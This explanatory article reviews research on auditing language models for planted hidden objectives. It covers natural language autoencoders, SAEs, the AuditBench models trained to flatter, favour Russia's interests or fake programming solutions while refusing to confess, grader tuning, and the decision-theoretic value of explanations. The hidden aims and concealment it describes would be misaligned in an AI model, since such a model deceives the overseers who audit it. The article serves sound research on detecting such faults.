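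Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the NLA an advantage by training it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor investigating an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Search worked well on the pretraining text because the agent often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The researchers describe the NLA as almost a distraction there. When the agent had all the training data, it assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched those. Search probably succeeded on the pretraining text mainly because the planted documents explained the fault so clearly, and real faults may have no such document.

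The SAE found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found, but it helped the auditor see what those habits had in common.

### Why the baseline is the same auditor without the tool

An agent looking for a planted objective has no list of possible objectives to choose from, so a random guess would almost never be right. Any competent agent would beat that baseline even with a useless tool, because it can question the model and think about the answers. Measuring what the tool adds requires comparing the agent with the same agent without the tool, given the same instructions, data and computing budget. Because the budget is fixed, this comparison also penalizes a bad tool for the time the agent wastes on it.

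The agent must also have no prior knowledge of the planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the 2025 paper. An agent already familiar with the experiment could name the objective without investigating, so no tool could improve its score.

### A grader tuned on 22 reports

Claude Opus 4.6 judged which reports had won. The researchers started from the grading instructions used by Bricken and colleagues, which gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals instead of its training data. They added a clause to credit evidence from the internals. Two researchers then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until Opus's verdicts matched theirs. They then froze the instructions and applied them to all runs.

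The match on those 22 reports doesn't show how often Opus would agree with people on new ones, because the researchers kept changing the instructions until it matched. Even 22 matches on fresh reports would be weak evidence, since the true agreement rate could still be as low as 87%. A 13% error rate would be about as large as the NLA's success rate.

The new clause was reasonable, but it mainly helps reports that use the tool under test. If Opus passes weak reports because they quote an NLA description that mentions reward models, some of the measured gain comes from grading errors. For such errors to explain the whole gain, Opus would have to wrongly pass at least nine more reports per hundred with the NLA than without it. Nothing in the published results points to errors that large, but the tuning exercise can't rule them out.

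A held-out check would need new reports from every combination of tools and data, collected after the instructions were final. At least two people should grade the reports without seeing each other's verdicts or Opus's. Ideally, the graders also wouldn't know which tools the auditor had, although that is hard to hide when a report quotes its evidence.

The overall agreement rate would not be enough, because so few reports should count as wins. The researchers would need the share of bad reports that Opus passes and the share of good ones it fails, separately for each tool. If Opus passed none of 59 bad NLA reports, the formula that sets the minimum sample for an alarm would give 95% confidence that it passes fewer than 5% of such reports. To include enough good reports, the researchers should sample extra reports from those Opus passed, then weight the results to match the original mix. If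 they changed the instructions after seeing the results, they would need another fresh set of reports.

### Fifty-six models and a gap between tools and agents

A tool that reveals one planted motive may be useless for others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and fake solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained each behaviour into the model using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the model confessing.

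The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then named ten possible behaviours. It succeeded if one of them was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 for each model.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Imitating the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
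| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it. The helper model generates many varied prompts for the agent. None of the three best tools needs access to activations.

Steering towards honesty shows why the baseline matters. The agent identified 22.3% of hidden behaviours with it, far better than random guessing, but would have done better without the tool. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An agent that knew the 14 behaviours and named ten at random would be right 71% of the time, more often than with any of these tools. Since every model has a planted behaviour, the success rate doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

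Five of the tools read or alter activations. On the easiest models, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering alone lowered it by 11 points, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models with the stronger training, the five tools lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

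SAEs did help in individual cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Other tools helped more. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with prefilling using a helper model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and named ten possible behaviours. In another, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

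They give three reasons for it. First, agents often ignored good tools, and never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, bad leads distracted them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly one-third as often as agents without them, and honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have. Third, agents failed to interpret good evidence. For one model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

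Standalone tests overestimate what an auditor can learn from a tool when the judge already knows the answer, because that judge can easily connect the tool's output to the planted behaviour. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, an independent test of NLAs, gives an example. For models that put exploitable flaws into reward functions, the score for strong evidence was 0.34, but the score for naming the behaviour from the descriptions was zero. The test used only five runs per model and didn't give the NLA to an agent, so it can't show how much an NLA would add to an audit.

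In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in user studies that SAE features that seemed helpful could hinder the people using them.

### What an explanation can be worth

Decision theory can separate the information in a tool's output from the auditor's ability to use it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe a decision with these parts:

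- States: the possible truths, such as whether a model has a hidden aim, with a prior probability for each.
- Actions: what the decision-maker can do, such as release the model or hold it back.
- Signal: what the decision-maker sees before acting, such as transcripts, a prediction or an explanation.
- Scoring rule: a number u(a, s) for each action a in each state s.

An ideal decision-maker knows how often each signal goes with each state, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. With signal V, its average score is

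R(V) = average over v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | v)]

An auditor without a signal must choose the same action in every case, so the best average score it can get is R(none) = max over a of E(u(a, s)). The value of the signal is R(V) − R(none). No auditor who sees only V can average more than R(V).

Now let X be everything the auditor already has, and let Z be an explanation computed from X. Guo and colleagues prove that

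R(X and Z) = R(X)

The ideal auditor could have computed Z itself, so seeing Z can't change its choice. Real auditors overlook things and run out of time, and an explanation can help them get closer to R(X).

For example, suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden aim. Releasing a harmless model scores 1, releasing a model with a hidden aim scores −9, and holding a model back scores 0. A suspicious remark appears in the transcripts of 18 of the 20 models with a hidden aim and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. A hurried auditor notices half of these remarks. A tool that searches the same transcripts finds 80% of them, regardless of which ones the auditor notices.

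| Auditor | Harmless models released | Models with a hidden aim released | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal, with the transcripts | 72 | 2 | 54 |
| Ideal, with the transcripts and the tool | 72 | 2 | 54 |
| Hurried, with the transcripts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hurried, relying only on the tool | 73.6 | 5.6 | 23.2 |
| Hurried, with the transcripts and the tool | 72.8 | 3.8 | 38.6 |

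Without the tool, the hurried auditor should hold back every model, because releasing those in which it noticed no remark would score 76 − 99 = −23. The tool contains no new information but raises this auditor's score by 38.6 points. If the auditor stops reading the transcripts and trusts the tool, the gain falls to 23.2 points. Distracted agents in AuditBench suffered this kind of loss.

A tool can raise the ideal score if it uses something the auditor doesn't have. If the tool also read the activations and exposed one of the two remaining models without new false alarms, the ideal score would rise to 63. An NLA can provide new information to an auditor who can only chat with a model, because that auditor doesn't have the model's weights.

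In the Haiku audit, the agents did worse with the full training data than with the pretraining text alone. An ideal auditor would have done at least as well with the full data, because it included the pretraining text. When searching the pretraining text already worked well, an NLA had less to add.

Guo and colleagues recommend calculating R(X) − R(none), the most that perfect use of the information could improve decisions, before testing an explanation on anyone. If that difference is small, no explanation of the information can help much. In an example about whether to perform a biopsy, the possible improvement was about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline score. The explanations alone allowed a much smaller improvement, so a doctor would still have had to read the patient's data. The last step is to give the explanation to some decision-makers and not others, and measure the difference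 in their decisions. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which providing an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Do planted faults predict natural ones?

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts in its activations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Natural behaviour is often a reaction to something in the conversation, which makes its cause harder to identify.

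*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". For each of 1,294 claims that an edit would change Gemma's behaviour, a language model read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers had already run each edit, so they knew the answer. The table gives AUROCs.

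| Model making the predictions | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The researchers aren't hostile to these tools, since Karvonen helped develop activation oracles and the other three helped develop NLAs.

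The tools changed Opus's answers. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 effective edits. A looser search found supporting clues for 47% of the effective edits and 30% of the ineffective ones. Adding these clues to predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

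Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden motive, and anyone with access to Gemma could run the edit instead of predicting its effect. The predictors also couldn't change the prompt or the activations, which a real investigator might be able to do. The result is therefore a reason for caution about NLAs, but it doesn't prove that they can't help with natural faults.

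Karvonen and colleagues tested the defence that NLAs are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. They took four case studies from the NLA paper, including the one in which Claude answered English messages in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the cause researchers had found with the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a developer who wants to know whether an NLA helped with an investigation should first ask a language model to guess the cause.

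Planted faults also vary in how easy they are to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied greatly with the training method. The tools often had more trouble when the researchers mixed the habit into the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards.

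But more realistic models are sometimes easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into likely words. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Crude training can therefore make a planted fault either easier or harder to find, so a developer can't correct for it by always adjusting a tool's score downward. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them most resemble a future model with a fault that nobody planted.
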